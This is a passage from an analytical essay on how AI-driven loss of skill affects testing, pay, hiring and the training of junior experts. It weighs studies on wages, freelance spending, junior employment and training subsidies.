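A test without AI can also measure the wrong skills. If a firm's lawyers will always have an AI assistant, the firm may learn more by letting applicants draft a document with one and then asking them to defend it. This would reward people who understand their work, including some who could not have produced it without AI.

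Theoretical computer scientists are trying something similar. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of their leading conferences, requires a video with every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The organizers worry that people who do this could not answer basic questions about their results.

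STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to appear on screen and explain the main results and the ideas behind the proofs, usually for 20 to 30 minutes. AI may help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, though they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Papers without a video count as withdrawn.

Authors and reviewers may both use AI. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose substantial use and limits each person to five submissions. STOC listed 1,665 papers for 2027, up from about 800 at each of the two previous meetings. If every paper came with a 25-minute video, watching them all once would take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee. That is manageable, but it shows how quickly the time needed for testing grows when AI makes the work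 itself easy to produce.

The video tests understanding, so someone who could never have found the proof can still pass by studying it afterwards, perhaps with an AI tutor. A recorded talk also leaves out follow-up questions, which are harder to prepare for. The organizers describe the new rules as experiments.

Universities face the same problem when they hire. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that a group of theory faculty wants hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and any number of earlier ones. The group also wants committees to examine more thoroughly whether candidates understand these works, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

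The July 2026 cutoff helps people who already have a record. A committee can count an established researcher's papers from before that date, when AI was less capable, but a student who starts now can never build such a list. The researcher keeps this advantage even if her skills have since faded, much as a licensed professional keeps the advantage of a license.

Fortnow expects other evidence to become less useful, because candidates will word their disclosures carefully or mislead once committees judge them by how much AI they used. Many recommendation letters already seem to be AI-written. An AI interviewer could question candidates about their research, though Fortnow suspects that departments would be uneasy about giving AI that job. Leef (2026), in *Let's Bring Back the Quodlibet*, proposes that universities revive an old form of oral examination for academic candidates.

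### Paying for human-made work

Some buyers care whether a person did the work, even if an AI could have done it equally well. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) cites several studies of this preference. Fuchs and colleagues found that people valued products more when they were labeled handmade. Bellaiche and colleagues found that a label naming a human author had a similar effect, even when the work itself was the same. Mandel and Imas ran auctions designed to reward honest bidding and found that even slight AI involvement greatly reduced how much bidders valued an artwork.

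Customers pay this extra money because a person made the work, not because skill is scarce. A mediocre potter can earn it for handmade pots, and a brilliant illustrator could lose it by letting AI fill in one background. It may still preserve skill indirectly, since someone who has to work without AI to satisfy customers will stay in practice.

The premium for human work also depends on proof, because buyers often can't tell from a finished picture or text how much of it a person made. If anyone can falsely claim to have worked by hand, honest artists lose the premium. McGurk and Khachaturov therefore want reliable ways to verify human work, designed to protect workers' bargaining power as well as reassure customers.

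There is little evidence so far that a premium for human work lasts in real markets. Cara, a website where artists show their portfolios, bans AI-generated submissions. McGurk and Khachaturov take this as an early sign that a separate market for human art is forming, but not as proof that the art sells for more. They also distinguish the appeal of a handmade object from the value of a therapist's attention or a doctor's responsibility for a diagnosis.

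Even if the premium lasts, McGurk and Khachaturov doubt that it will support many workers. They point out that industrialization did not generally make skilled artisans richer. In many trades, factories made similar goods more cheaply, which drove down the earnings of people who still made them by hand.

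## How the gain is split among experts, employers, clients and AI companies

A skill can become more valuable without its owner earning more. Suppose the junior lawyers at a patent firm can no longer draft without AI, and only one senior lawyer still can. She is now worth an extra $60,000 a year to the firm because she keeps work from going out late or wrong. But her salary doesn't rise automatically, and the firm, its clients or the AI company may end up with the money instead.

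If rival firms can see the lawyer's skill and could use it themselves, they will make her offers, and her own firm will have to give her much of the $60,000 to keep her. If her skill is useful only with the firm's own files and systems, or if outsiders can't see it, nobody makes an offer and the firm keeps the money. Clients get the money if several firms have a lawyer like her and undercut one another's fees. If the other lawyers can't work without the drafting assistant, the company that sells it can charge more, which reduces the firm's gain.

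Most of the evidence on this split comes from studies of AI adoption, which don't test anyone's skills. In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that freelancers are losing skills, but bases this on interviews and earlier research.

### Experts with something to show

Employers seem to pay more for a skill they can see. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) studied online professional profiles and job advertisements in American industries such as finance, information and professional services. Workers whose profiles listed a generative AI skill started new jobs at about 8–9% higher pay than others in the same occupation, firm and city.

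This premium is for knowing how to use AI, so it is weak evidence about the pay of people who can manage without it. The workers who list such skills may also be more able or more ambitious, and Azar and colleagues don't claim that the skills caused the higher pay. Starting pay was lower where more workers listed these skills, as one would expect if a visible skill pays well only while few people have it, though other explanations are possible.

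Freelancers have more trouble showing what they know. In *Upskilling with Generative AI*, Imteyaz (2026) surveyed and interviewed freelancers who use AI to learn and found that they often had no credible way to prove their new skills to clients. The paper calls these skills "invisible competencies".

### Lawyers and physicists who train AI

AI companies now buy expertise too, paying specialists to write training material for AI models and grade the models' answers, usually through platforms such as Mercor. In October 2026, recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report.

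Ordinary rates are much lower. A general Mercor listing, *Expert Model Trainer*, offers $50 to $140 an hour. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a page on the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, put the median at $50 in December 2026. That figure is based on 3,262 advertised rates for work ranging from expert review to transcription.

The amount of work matters as much as the rate. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's website gave an average rate of $86 an hour and total payments of about $2 million a day. That comes to about 23,000 paid hours a day, or eight hours each for about 2,900 people. By November, the company said its network had more than five million experts, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Payments have probably grown since January, but even if they were ten times as high, they would average only $4 a day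 per person, so most people in the network can't be earning much from it.

These fees are the clearest case of experts collecting a gain, because the buyers have money and want what the experts know. But they aren't evidence of a scarcity premium, because AI companies would want a physicist's judgment even if every other physicist had kept theirs. The fees also may not last if the experts' answers help to train a replacement. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* lists domain expertise and credentials as by far the biggest influence on a trainer's pay, but a lawyer keeps her credentials even if her unaided skill has faded.

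Buyers also pay very different rates for what looks like the same expertise. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares platforms' median advertised rates for US residents in a category that covers law, medicine and finance. The medians ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. The category is broad, so some of this gap must come from different kinds of work. Still, an expert who knows only one platform could easily accept far less than another would pay.

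Even experts who never do this work might benefit from it, since a lawyer with a standing offer of $400 an hour has a good argument for a raise. The argument is weaker if her employer knows the offer might end after a few weeks.

### What employers can keep

An employer can hold down pay only if workers don't leave, and American workers in jobs exposed to AI have been leaving less often. Azar and colleagues compared jobs near the top of the exposure range with jobs near the bottom, before and after ChatGPT's release. The rate of moves directly from one employer to another fell by 2.8 percentage points more in the highly exposed jobs, a drop of more than a quarter. By 2026, pay for new positions had fallen almost 11% relative to the less exposed jobs. A government survey of all workers, including those who stayed in their jobs, shows a smaller relative fall in pay of 4.9% in 2025, with no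 detectable effect on the number of jobs.

Workers also became less sensitive to pay. In the most exposed fifth of the data, a 1% pay cut would have raised a worker's chance of leaving by about 5% before ChatGPT and by about 3% afterwards. Azar and colleagues use a standard formula to convert this into the gap between what a worker brings in and what she earns, as a share of her pay:

gap = 1 ÷ (2 × percentage change in the chance of leaving for a 1% change in pay)

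The factor of 2 comes from assuming that higher pay attracts new workers as strongly as it retains existing ones. The unrounded estimates are 5.158 and 2.947, so the gap rises from about 10% to 17% of wages. An employer would once have kept about $10 of what the worker brought in for every $100 in wages, and would now keep $17.

The calculation illustrates what the change in workers' behaviour could mean for employers, but Azar and colleagues did not measure how much any worker brought in. They also warn that the formula can fail, for example where workers bargain over pay. The gap for the least exposed fifth was already about 27% before ChatGPT by the same formula, so employers' power over pay seems to have grown most where it had been weakest.

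By 2026, pay for new junior positions in highly exposed jobs had fallen about 7.5% relative to pay for those in less exposed jobs, compared with 3.2% for mid-level positions. Pay for senior positions showed no clear change. Workers at all three levels left their employers less often.

The study gives little sign that firms are now competing for experienced people. If they were, one would expect more senior workers to leave for better offers, or employers to pay more to fill senior positions, and the study finds neither. It could have missed some raises, because it measures pay for new positions and an employer might pay an existing expert more to stay.

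The results don't show that skill loss made workers stay. Employers may need less of the work that AI can do, which would leave workers with fewer jobs to move to. Skill loss could also keep workers from leaving, since someone who can't work without her employer's AI system may be nervous about changing jobs, but nobody tested the workers' skills. The size of the pay effect is also uncertain. Azar and colleagues reweighted the government data to make the exposed and less exposed occupations more comparable, and without the reweighting the estimated fall in pay is almost three quarters smaller.

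### The 6.7% wage gap

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) says more directly that employers are keeping the gain. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo Global Management, an investment manager rather than an independent research body. They compared 11 occupations in which people had used Anthropic's AI for at least half of the tasks with 310 others. The 11 include computer programmers, data entry keyers and customer service representatives.

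From 2023 to 2025, pay after inflation in the 11 occupations was 6.7% lower than expected from the trend in other occupations. Edlich and Slok found no effect on employment and suggest that firms are keeping the benefits of AI by holding down wages. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 for each of the 5.8 million workers affected. The gap was largest, at 10.7%, in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, and there was no clear gap in the highest-paid quarter.

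The 6.7% gap depends heavily on where Edlich and Slok draw the line between the two groups. When they include occupations in which people used AI for at least 40% of tasks, the gap shrinks to 1.9%. When they require 60%, it is 1.7% and could easily be due to chance. The 6.7% figure is more than three times as large as either of these estimates, although they say it sits between the two and call the result robust.

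Their own list of occupations also suggests a smaller effect. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay fell by an average of 0.9% in the 11 occupations and rose by 0.4% across all 321. The main estimate compares 2023–2025 with the average of the previous eight years, so it may include changes that began before ChatGPT.

Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) points out another possible cause. Companies building data centres for AI need electricians and construction workers, which may have raised those workers' pay. These workers are in the comparison group, so any such rise would make pay in the 11 occupations look worse even if AI had not affected it.

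The choice of occupations also depends on who uses one company's product. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) changed only which AI platform supplied the usage data in an analysis of employment, and the estimated effect changed by a factor of 1.9. Data on one company's consumer users gave an effect in the opposite direction from data on its business users.

Even a well-established wage gap would not show that employers had kept the money, because a firm that pays its staff less might pass the savings on to its customers or spend them on AI. Edlich and Slok have no data on profits or prices. Their paper, like the study by Azar and colleagues, is about AI adoption and does not measure what workers can do without AI.

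### Freelancers who correct what AI wrote

Clients gain when many suppliers compete for the same work. Suppose AI cuts the cost of preparing a patent application from $10,000 to $6,000. If only one firm has the tool, it can still charge $10,000 and keep the difference. Once its rivals have the tool too, they will undercut each other and the fee will fall towards $6,000 plus a normal profit.

Freelancers constantly face this kind of competition. Those interviewed for Rajpal's ongoing study say clients now often give routine work to AI. When the result sounds machine-made or contains mistakes, the client hires a freelancer to correct it and pays less than for original work.

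Rajpal argues that this arrangement weakens freelancers' skills. Most of them learn through paid work, and a content writer who spends the day correcting an AI's errors is no longer practising writing. Clients tend to treat correction as work almost anyone can do, although finding a mistake in fluent text can be harder than writing the text from scratch. The job may therefore demand as much skill as before, or more, while the pay falls.

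Even before ChatGPT, as machine translation improved, agencies increasingly hired translators to repair machine drafts for less than the price of a full translation. Rajpal notes that translators at least had professional associations that published guidance on rates, while most online freelancers have no such association.

Part of the discount may come from how people judge effort rather than from competition. Rajpal cites research by Kim and colleagues in which people paid less for work done with AI, even when its quality was the same, because they thought the worker had put in less effort. An expert who finds a dangerous error in ten minutes could be badly underpaid by people who judge work this way.

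The evidence that freelancers are losing skills is thin. Rajpal's short position paper draws on an unfinished interview study and doesn't give the number of people interviewed. Rajpal also worked on Imteyaz's study, so the two are not fully independent. Interviews can show that some freelancers now earn less for correcting AI than they once earned for writing, but finding out whether they also write worse would require testing them.

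### Three cents on the dollar

Companies' spending records give a rough idea of how much clients save when they replace freelancers with AI, and how much of that saving goes to AI companies. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used data from Ramp, an expense-management company where Stevens is a director, to follow firms that had bought work through sites such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. By the third quarter of 2025, these sites' share of the firms' total spending had fallen from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic had risen from zero to 2.85%.

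Stevens then compared the firms that had relied most on freelancers with those that had relied on them least. For every dollar the first group cut from its freelance spending relative to the second, its spending on AI rose by only 3 cents. In the next most reliant group, the figure was 30 cents, and Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between the two. If so, clients kept at least 70 cents of each dollar that freelancers lost.

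The 3-cent figure is less precise than it looks. The study also reports that the most reliant firms cut freelancers' share of their spending by 15 percentage points and raised AI's share by 0.8 points, which would imply about 5 cents. The study covers only two AI companies and leaves out the cost of staff who set up and maintain the systems.

The comparison also removes any increase in AI spending shared by the two groups. If every firm had started to spend the same share of its budget on AI, the result would have been zero cents, however large that share was. AI companies may therefore have collected much more from these firms than 3 cents on the dollar suggests. Most of that money can't have been money that used to go to freelancers, because AI's share of total spending rose by more than five times as much as the freelance sites' share fell.

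Some of the fall in freelance spending would have happened anyway. A firm that hired many freelancers in early 2022 may have been in the middle of a large project, and its spending would have dropped when the project ended. Stevens acknowledges that the firms most reliant on freelancers were already spending unusually large amounts in late 2021. The data also can't show whether AI did the work as well as the freelancers had, or whether the work was done at all.

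The study measures how firms changed their spending as they adopted AI. Its findings do not depend on whether freelancers or the firms' own staff had lost any skill.

### What an AI company can charge

Skill loss can increase how much a seller can charge for AI. Suppose a worker produces output worth 140 with an AI tool and 100 without it. The seller can charge her at most 40, because at any higher price she would do better to work alone. If she relies on the tool until her unaided output falls to 80, the seller can charge up to 60.

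She still produces 140 with the tool, so her loss of skill hasn't increased output. If the seller always charges the maximum, she used to keep 100 after paying for the tool and now keeps 80. The seller gets the other 20 without having improved the product. If her employer pays for the tool, the employer bears the loss instead, at least until the next pay negotiation.

Competition usually keeps the price well below this ceiling. Suppose a rival tool would leave her with 125 after she had paid for it. The first seller can then charge at most 15. This limit is the same whether she could produce 100 or 80 alone, because her best alternative is now the rival tool.

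The table gives the highest price the first seller could charge in several invented cases.

| Her alternatives to the tool | Unaided output of 100 | Unaided output of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 40 | 60 |
| Working alone, or a poor rival tool that leaves her 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Working alone, or a good rival tool that leaves her 125 | 15 | 15 |
| The same good rival, but switching costs her 10 | 25 | 25 |

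Cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, can serve as the good rival. They limit prices particularly well because a firm that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if other sellers raise their prices together. Running it still costs money, and it may not do the work as well. If an open model left the worker only 90, it would give her some protection once her own skill had declined, but less than a good rival would.

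The last row of the table is about dependence on a particular AI product. A lawyer who can't draft without AI may still find it easy to switch between drafting assistants. But a lawyer who has spent years building up prompts, templates and habits in one assistant will accept a higher price before she leaves, even if she can still draft well alone. A seller who wants to raise prices may therefore gain more by making it hard to switch than by waiting for customers to lose their skills.

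None of the spending or wage studies tests whether AI companies earn more from users who have lost skills. Researchers could test this directly by raising the price of the same tool for workers with similar jobs but different levels of unaided skill, and recording who cancelled. The example suggests that more and less skilled workers would respond similarly as long as good rival tools were available. Employers would then have little reason to pay for unaided practice just to get a cheaper subscription, though they might regret not doing so if only one suitable tool were later available.

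## Why employers may train too few new experts

Employers have long paid for juniors to practice unaided without having to plan it, because the routine work they gave juniors also trained them. Harker (2026), in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, gives the example of a new lawyer writing a document that a partner had to check and often redo. Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that firms paid for such work because it turned juniors into partners, and that what the juniors produced offset part of the cost.

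Suppose a junior patent lawyer earns $90,000 a year and takes up $30,000 worth of a partner's time. Without her, the firm would have to spend $100,000 a year to get the same drafts, so training her costs it a net $20,000 a year. If an AI assistant can then produce those drafts for $10,000, her work saves the firm only that much, and the net cost of training her rises to $110,000 a year. Over three years, that comes to $330,000 instead of $60,000, although she is just as capable as earlier recruits.

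Something similar happened in operating theatres before ChatGPT. Harker cites the researcher Matt Beane, who observed that surgical robots left trainee surgeons with less time operating. Hospitals still wanted experienced surgeons, but trainees no longer gained as much experience in an ordinary working day.

### A shortage that starts ten years late

In a profession of 1,000 people with thirty-year careers, about 33 people would start and 33 would retire each year. The table shows what would happen if employers cut entry by 40%, to 20 people a year, and returned to the old rate after ten years. The figures are rounded and based on nobody leaving early.

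| Years since the cut began | Under ten years' experience | Ten or more years' experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 333 | 667 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 667 | 867 |
| 20 | 333 | 533 | 867 |
| 30 | 333 | 533 | 867 |
| 40 | 333 | 667 | 1,000 |

For the first decade after the cut, the number of experienced people doesn't change, because everyone who reaches ten years' experience started before it. After that, 33 experienced people retire each year and only 20 replace them. By the time anyone notices a shortage, hiring has returned to normal, and more hiring would take another ten years to help.

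If demand holds steady and its elasticity is 2, the 533 experienced people would earn about 12% more, according to the scarcity premium formula. But many of today's experts would retire before the shortage starts. Someone with twenty years' experience when the cut begins, for example, retires in year 10. Such people often decide whom a firm hires, and they have little personal reason to prevent a shortage that starts after they leave. The few people hired during the cut would gain the most, because they would spend their whole senior careers in a profession short of experts.

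Even for them, a premium twenty years away is far from certain. AI may learn to do the senior work before then. Experts could also retire later, and if they all worked four years longer, the shortage in year 20 would disappear.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on junior jobs comes from ADP, which processes payrolls for American employers. For their August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, these firms' employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

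This 19% is not directly comparable with the 16% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in November 2025, because the older figure was adjusted for events at each firm. On the new, simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in eleven months.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and there was no similar gap in base pay. Employment of young people fell in occupations where workers mainly use AI to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where they mainly use it to support their own work.

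Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. Adjusting for education might remove a rival cause, but it might also remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books.

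Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) examine the decisions of individual employers more directly in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They combined job advertisements with the online résumés of about 65 million American workers, and counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These firms made up under 4% of the total but had about 16% of the jobs.

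Before 2023, junior employment at these firms followed the same path as at other firms. It then fell by about 9% relative to other firms over six quarters, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend. The fall again came mainly from slower hiring. Juniors were less likely than before to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted.

The advertisements also suggest that junior jobs came to include fewer tasks that AI can do, without clearly gaining tasks that had belonged to senior staff. Moving on to harder work sooner might have helped juniors learn faster and make up for some of the lost practice, but there is little sign that this happened.

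Hiring began to fall surprisingly early, when firms had had little time to automate work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon, and that hiring could recover if those expectations were too high. But their data end in early 2025, and AI has improved so much since then that I wouldn't count on such a recovery.

New companies show a similar pattern. Researchers from Harvard and the business school INSEAD found that entry-level hiring was 15% lower at startups built around AI than at comparable startups without it, according to Stan (2026), *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds*. Founders of AI startups may prefer experienced staff for other reasons, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a change in hiring within the same firm.

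### Research assistants, a smaller decline

Economists train partly by working as research assistants. They clean data, write code and run the first calculations in return for experience, modest pay and a reference. AI can now do much of this work, so one might expect assistant jobs to be disappearing.

Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, found that the share of National Bureau of Economic Research working papers crediting a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% afterwards. The study covered 11,718 papers issued from 2018 to October 2026. Some of the fall may be a return to normal, because credits were unusually common in 2021 and 2022. Compared with 2018 and 2019 alone, the share fell by only two to two and a half percentage points, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

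Credits to assistants generally did not fall further in fields where more authors said they had used AI. The exception was a small series on statistical methods. In 2026, only 2 of its 28 papers (7%) thanked an assistant, compared with between 29% and 52% in each earlier year. Eight of the 28 disclosed AI use. The drop is striking, but Wallsten found it after looking through every field, and an unusual result somewhere was to be expected.

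Published papers also lag behind the research. Tools that can carry out a long statistical task with little supervision arrived only in 2025, so many papers from 2026 may describe work done without them. Wallsten's own methods better show what is now possible, since Claude, Anthropic's AI, collected and classified the papers and drafted the text under Wallsten's direction.

In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, says he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI systems over 20 staff members who had or were working towards doctorates. Many friends and former colleagues disagreed. Nobody has made this swap, but a council that did would still get its analysis and would stop training 20 people who might later run it.

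### Interest rates and other explanations

Junior hiring might have weakened even without AI. Harker points out that job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, whose analysis of 238 million advertisements Harker cites, also link the fall to higher rates. Many exposed jobs are in finance, information and professional services, which are sensitive to the cost of borrowing.

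According to the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, unemployment among young people without degrees also rose at a similar pace, although they mostly work in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests that something is hurting young workers in general. But a problem that affected all young workers equally would not explain the gap in the payroll data between exposed and unexposed jobs.

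The interest-rate explanation has also become less convincing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains when they account for occupations' sensitivity to rates, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. Hosseini and Lichtinger find no sign that juniors at AI-adopting firms were unusually sensitive to changes in monetary policy. Higher rates probably contributed to the first fall in job advertisements, but they don't easily explain why young workers in exposed jobs were still falling behind in 2026. Other possible causes include offshoring and the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology, though the payroll gap remains when technology firms are excluded.

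The effect on training depends on why employers are hiring fewer junior workers. They are likely to hire again after a period of high interest rates, but they may not if AI keeps doing the junior work.

### Who pays for a skill that can leave

A firm often won't train juniors at a loss, even if it expects to need experts in ten years. The economist Gary Becker explained why in 1962. Suppose a firm spends $60,000 on training that makes a lawyer worth $20,000 a year more to any employer. Rivals will offer her the extra $20,000, so the firm that trained her won't get its money back whether it matches their offers or loses her.

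As *Managing the Human Fallback* recounts, Becker's theory implies that workers pay for portable skills themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn, so training can still happen. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) build a model of automation around the same trade-off, with young people choosing between earning more now and gaining experience that will raise their pay later.

AI makes this bargain harder to strike. In the example at the start of this section, the firm used to lose $20,000 a year training the junior lawyer on a salary of $90,000. She could have covered that loss by working for $70,000. Once AI can do her drafts, she would have to work for nothing and also pay the firm $20,000 a year.

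Few graduates have that kind of money, and *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) explains why they can't easily borrow it. A bank can't repossess a lawyer's judgment the way it can repossess a house. Much of what an expert teaches also can't be written down, so a court could not easily establish whether a junior had received the training she paid for. Juniors have therefore mainly exchanged their labour for training, and AI reduces the value of that labour.

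*Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, calls the result a coordination failure. Each firm saves money by not hiring juniors, but if no firm hires them, none can later hire experienced people from the others. This is a real danger, but it depends on juniors being unable to pay for their own training. If they could pay, a firm would not lose money on a recruit who later left.

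The commentary also argues that part of a senior employee's knowledge concerns the firm's own clients and history, which no outsider can bring. By Becker's reasoning, firms should be more likely to keep this part of training, because rivals won't pay workers extra for what it teaches. The firm can share the cost of the training with the worker and keep some of the return.

Employers may also pay to teach portable skills when workers don't readily change jobs. Azar and colleagues found that Americans in exposed jobs have been switching employers less often. If that continues, firms will keep more of the benefit of the training they pay for, which should make them somewhat more willing to provide it. The junior hiring figures suggest this effect has so far been too weak to matter much.

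### How much work keeps a skill alive

A firm must also decide how much practice to give its current employees. *Managing the Human Fallback* models this decision mathematically. In the model, the AI does better work than the employee when it functions, but it sometimes fails, and then she has to do the job alone. The firm chooses what share of the work to route through her. A larger share lowers output now, because she is worse than the AI, but builds or preserves her skill for later.

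Her skill stays level if that share equals

γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

where π is the probability that the AI fails, γ is how quickly skill fades when the AI does the work, and φ is how quickly she learns by staying involved. With more work than this she improves, and with less she gets worse.

The paper's illustrations often set γ at 0.3 and φ at 0.5. With these values, she must take part in 75% of the work to keep her skill if the AI fails 20% of the time, and about 98% if it fails 1% of the time. A more reliable AI therefore makes her skill more expensive to maintain, while the firm needs it less often.

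A firm whose workers can't leave gives the most practice to the least skilled. They have the most to learn, and the firm only needs them to be good enough to take over in an emergency, so it has no reason to turn them into outstanding experts.

The formula depends on the main model's assumption that people learn best from a mixture of watching a working AI and taking over when it fails. Under that assumption, they learn almost nothing from a nearly perfect AI. But the people who practised cover letters with AI learned from good examples, without any AI failures. In another version of the paper's model, people learn only from working alongside a functioning AI, and the share of work needed to keep a skill is γ ÷ (φ + γ), or 37.5% with the same values, however reliable the AI is. More reliable AI would still reduce the firm's need for a backup, but it would not make one harder to keep.

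### What changes when workers can leave

In the model, workers then choose between two identical firms that pay the same wage for the same skill. If workers don't care much which firm teaches them more, Becker's prediction holds, and each firm gives its workers less practice than it would if they had to stay.

If workers care a great deal about building their skills, a firm can attract them by offering practice, so it has a reason to train them even though they may later leave. But competition leads firms to offer this practice mainly to people who are already nearly as good as the AI. Having these people do the work reduces output only slightly, and improving further raises their future pay the most. A firm that competes for talent may therefore train its better staff well and leave beginners to rely on the AI.

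One firm can also profit from workers the other has trained. In one numerical example, a firm that gives its workers full practice earns 7.465 per worker, while a rival that gives none earns 7.732, about 3.6% more. The rival benefits because some of the trained workers later join it. However, the AI in this example fails 72% of the time at first and 48% later, and firms would be unlikely to trust such a system with most of their work. The example shows that free-riding can be profitable in principle, but it is little evidence of how often it would be.

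New workers may also have little power to choose jobs that build their skills. A lawyer with three job offers can ask which firm will let her draft documents herself, but when entry-level jobs are scarce, a graduate with only one offer will probably take it, however little she would learn.

### Learning from a weaker expert

Counting junior jobs may understate the damage. In Ide's model, juniors learn by working beside an expert and eventually become as skilled as that expert. The best experts take on several juniors each, so good methods spread and the economy grows.

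Suppose the best patent lawyer in a city has four juniors. AI takes over half of their work, so she needs only two. The other two go to a weaker lawyer, who previously could not find affordable staff. All four still have jobs, and the city's legal output rises at once because both lawyers now have teams. But two of the juniors learn from a weaker teacher and later pass on what they learned to juniors of their own, so output then grows more slowly than it would have without the AI.

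AI could also have the opposite effect. If it saved the best lawyer enough time to run three teams of two, six juniors would learn from her instead of four. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked where displaced juniors go. There are only anecdotes of graduates taking jobs at smaller, less prestigious firms. The model also rules out learning from the AI itself, which several trials described earlier found possible.

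Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, is more hopeful, at least about pay. Gaur uses online résumés to estimate how experience in one occupation prepares people for another, as work as a financial analyst may prepare someone to become a financial manager. In the model, when AI reduces the value of a first job, young people can start in a different one. Their choices spread the effects of automation more evenly, so relative wages change less than they would if people kept to the same career paths.

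The two models are compatible. In Gaur's model, workers can choose a different first occupation, but moving from law to nursing doesn't add to the supply of patent lawyers. In Ide's, juniors can lose access to the best teachers even if their pay hardly changes. Young workers could therefore do reasonably well while a profession loses expertise.

In Gaur's model, automating one job can also lead firms to automate jobs further up the ladder, probably because fewer people gain the experience needed for the higher jobs, which makes them more expensive to fill. If so, the experts in the cohort example might not keep their 12% premium for long, because it would encourage employers to automate their work.

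### Paying for practice

A government could subsidize junior jobs. In the junior lawyer example, bringing the cost of training back to its old level would take $90,000 a year for each recruit. If the government paid this for all 33 people who join the profession of 1,000 each year, and employers would have hired 20 of them anyway, each of the 13 extra recruits would cost the government about $225,000 per year of training. Paying only for recruits above a firm's recent average would be cheaper, but it would favour firms that had already cut their hiring.

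A subsidy for junior jobs doesn't guarantee that anyone learns. A firm could collect it and have the recruit paste documents into an AI. It would help to pay part of the subsidy only after the recruit passes a test without AI. In Ide's model, a subsidy that creates jobs under weak experts may also do little to spread the best skills.

Repayment contracts would put more of the cost of training on the worker. The firm pays for her training, and she agrees to repay some of it if she leaves within a few years. This discourages rivals from poaching her and requires no public money. But after three years at $110,000 a year, she could owe $330,000, and a firm that had taught her almost nothing might still demand repayment. Such contracts would also make it harder to leave, which would weaken the competition that gives firms a reason to offer good practice. They seem better suited to a short course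 with a known price than to years of learning at work.

Firms can also reserve some work for practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* lists several ways to do this, such as requiring people to handle a minimum number of cases alone before they get AI, or to commit to a judgment before they consult it. Shell, the energy company, has early-career employees frame a problem themselves before using AI. But applying such rules mechanically may hinder learning. In the trial by Fischer and colleagues, students who had to read alone before using an AI tutor learned less than those who had the tutor from the start.

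Reserved practice is the most direct remedy of the three, but a firm that offers it still pays to train people who may leave. Brookings suggests that industry associations and credentialing bodies have a role in solving this problem. If a profession required every new member to complete a certain number of supervised cases without AI, no firm could undercut its rivals by skipping them. The rule would also make each junior more expensive, so firms might hire even fewer unless a subsidy covered part of the cost.

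Cheaper training would avoid some of these trade-offs. If an AI tutor took over half of the partner's corrections, the firm in the example would save $15,000 a year, far less than the $90,000 it had lost. But if better teaching cut the training period from three years to one, the total cost would fall from $330,000 to $110,000. No trial has yet shown that AI can shorten professional training that much. Firms could find out by giving some juniors a well-designed tutor and testing how soon they can work alone.

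## How one person's offloading can harm others

A firm that stops training juniors leaves other firms with fewer experts to hire. Workers can harm one another in a similar way. Other people, including whoever trains the next drafting assistant, can learn from a claim that a patent lawyer drafts herself, but they learn less if AI writes it. She has little reason to consider this when deciding how to work, because the loss falls on others.

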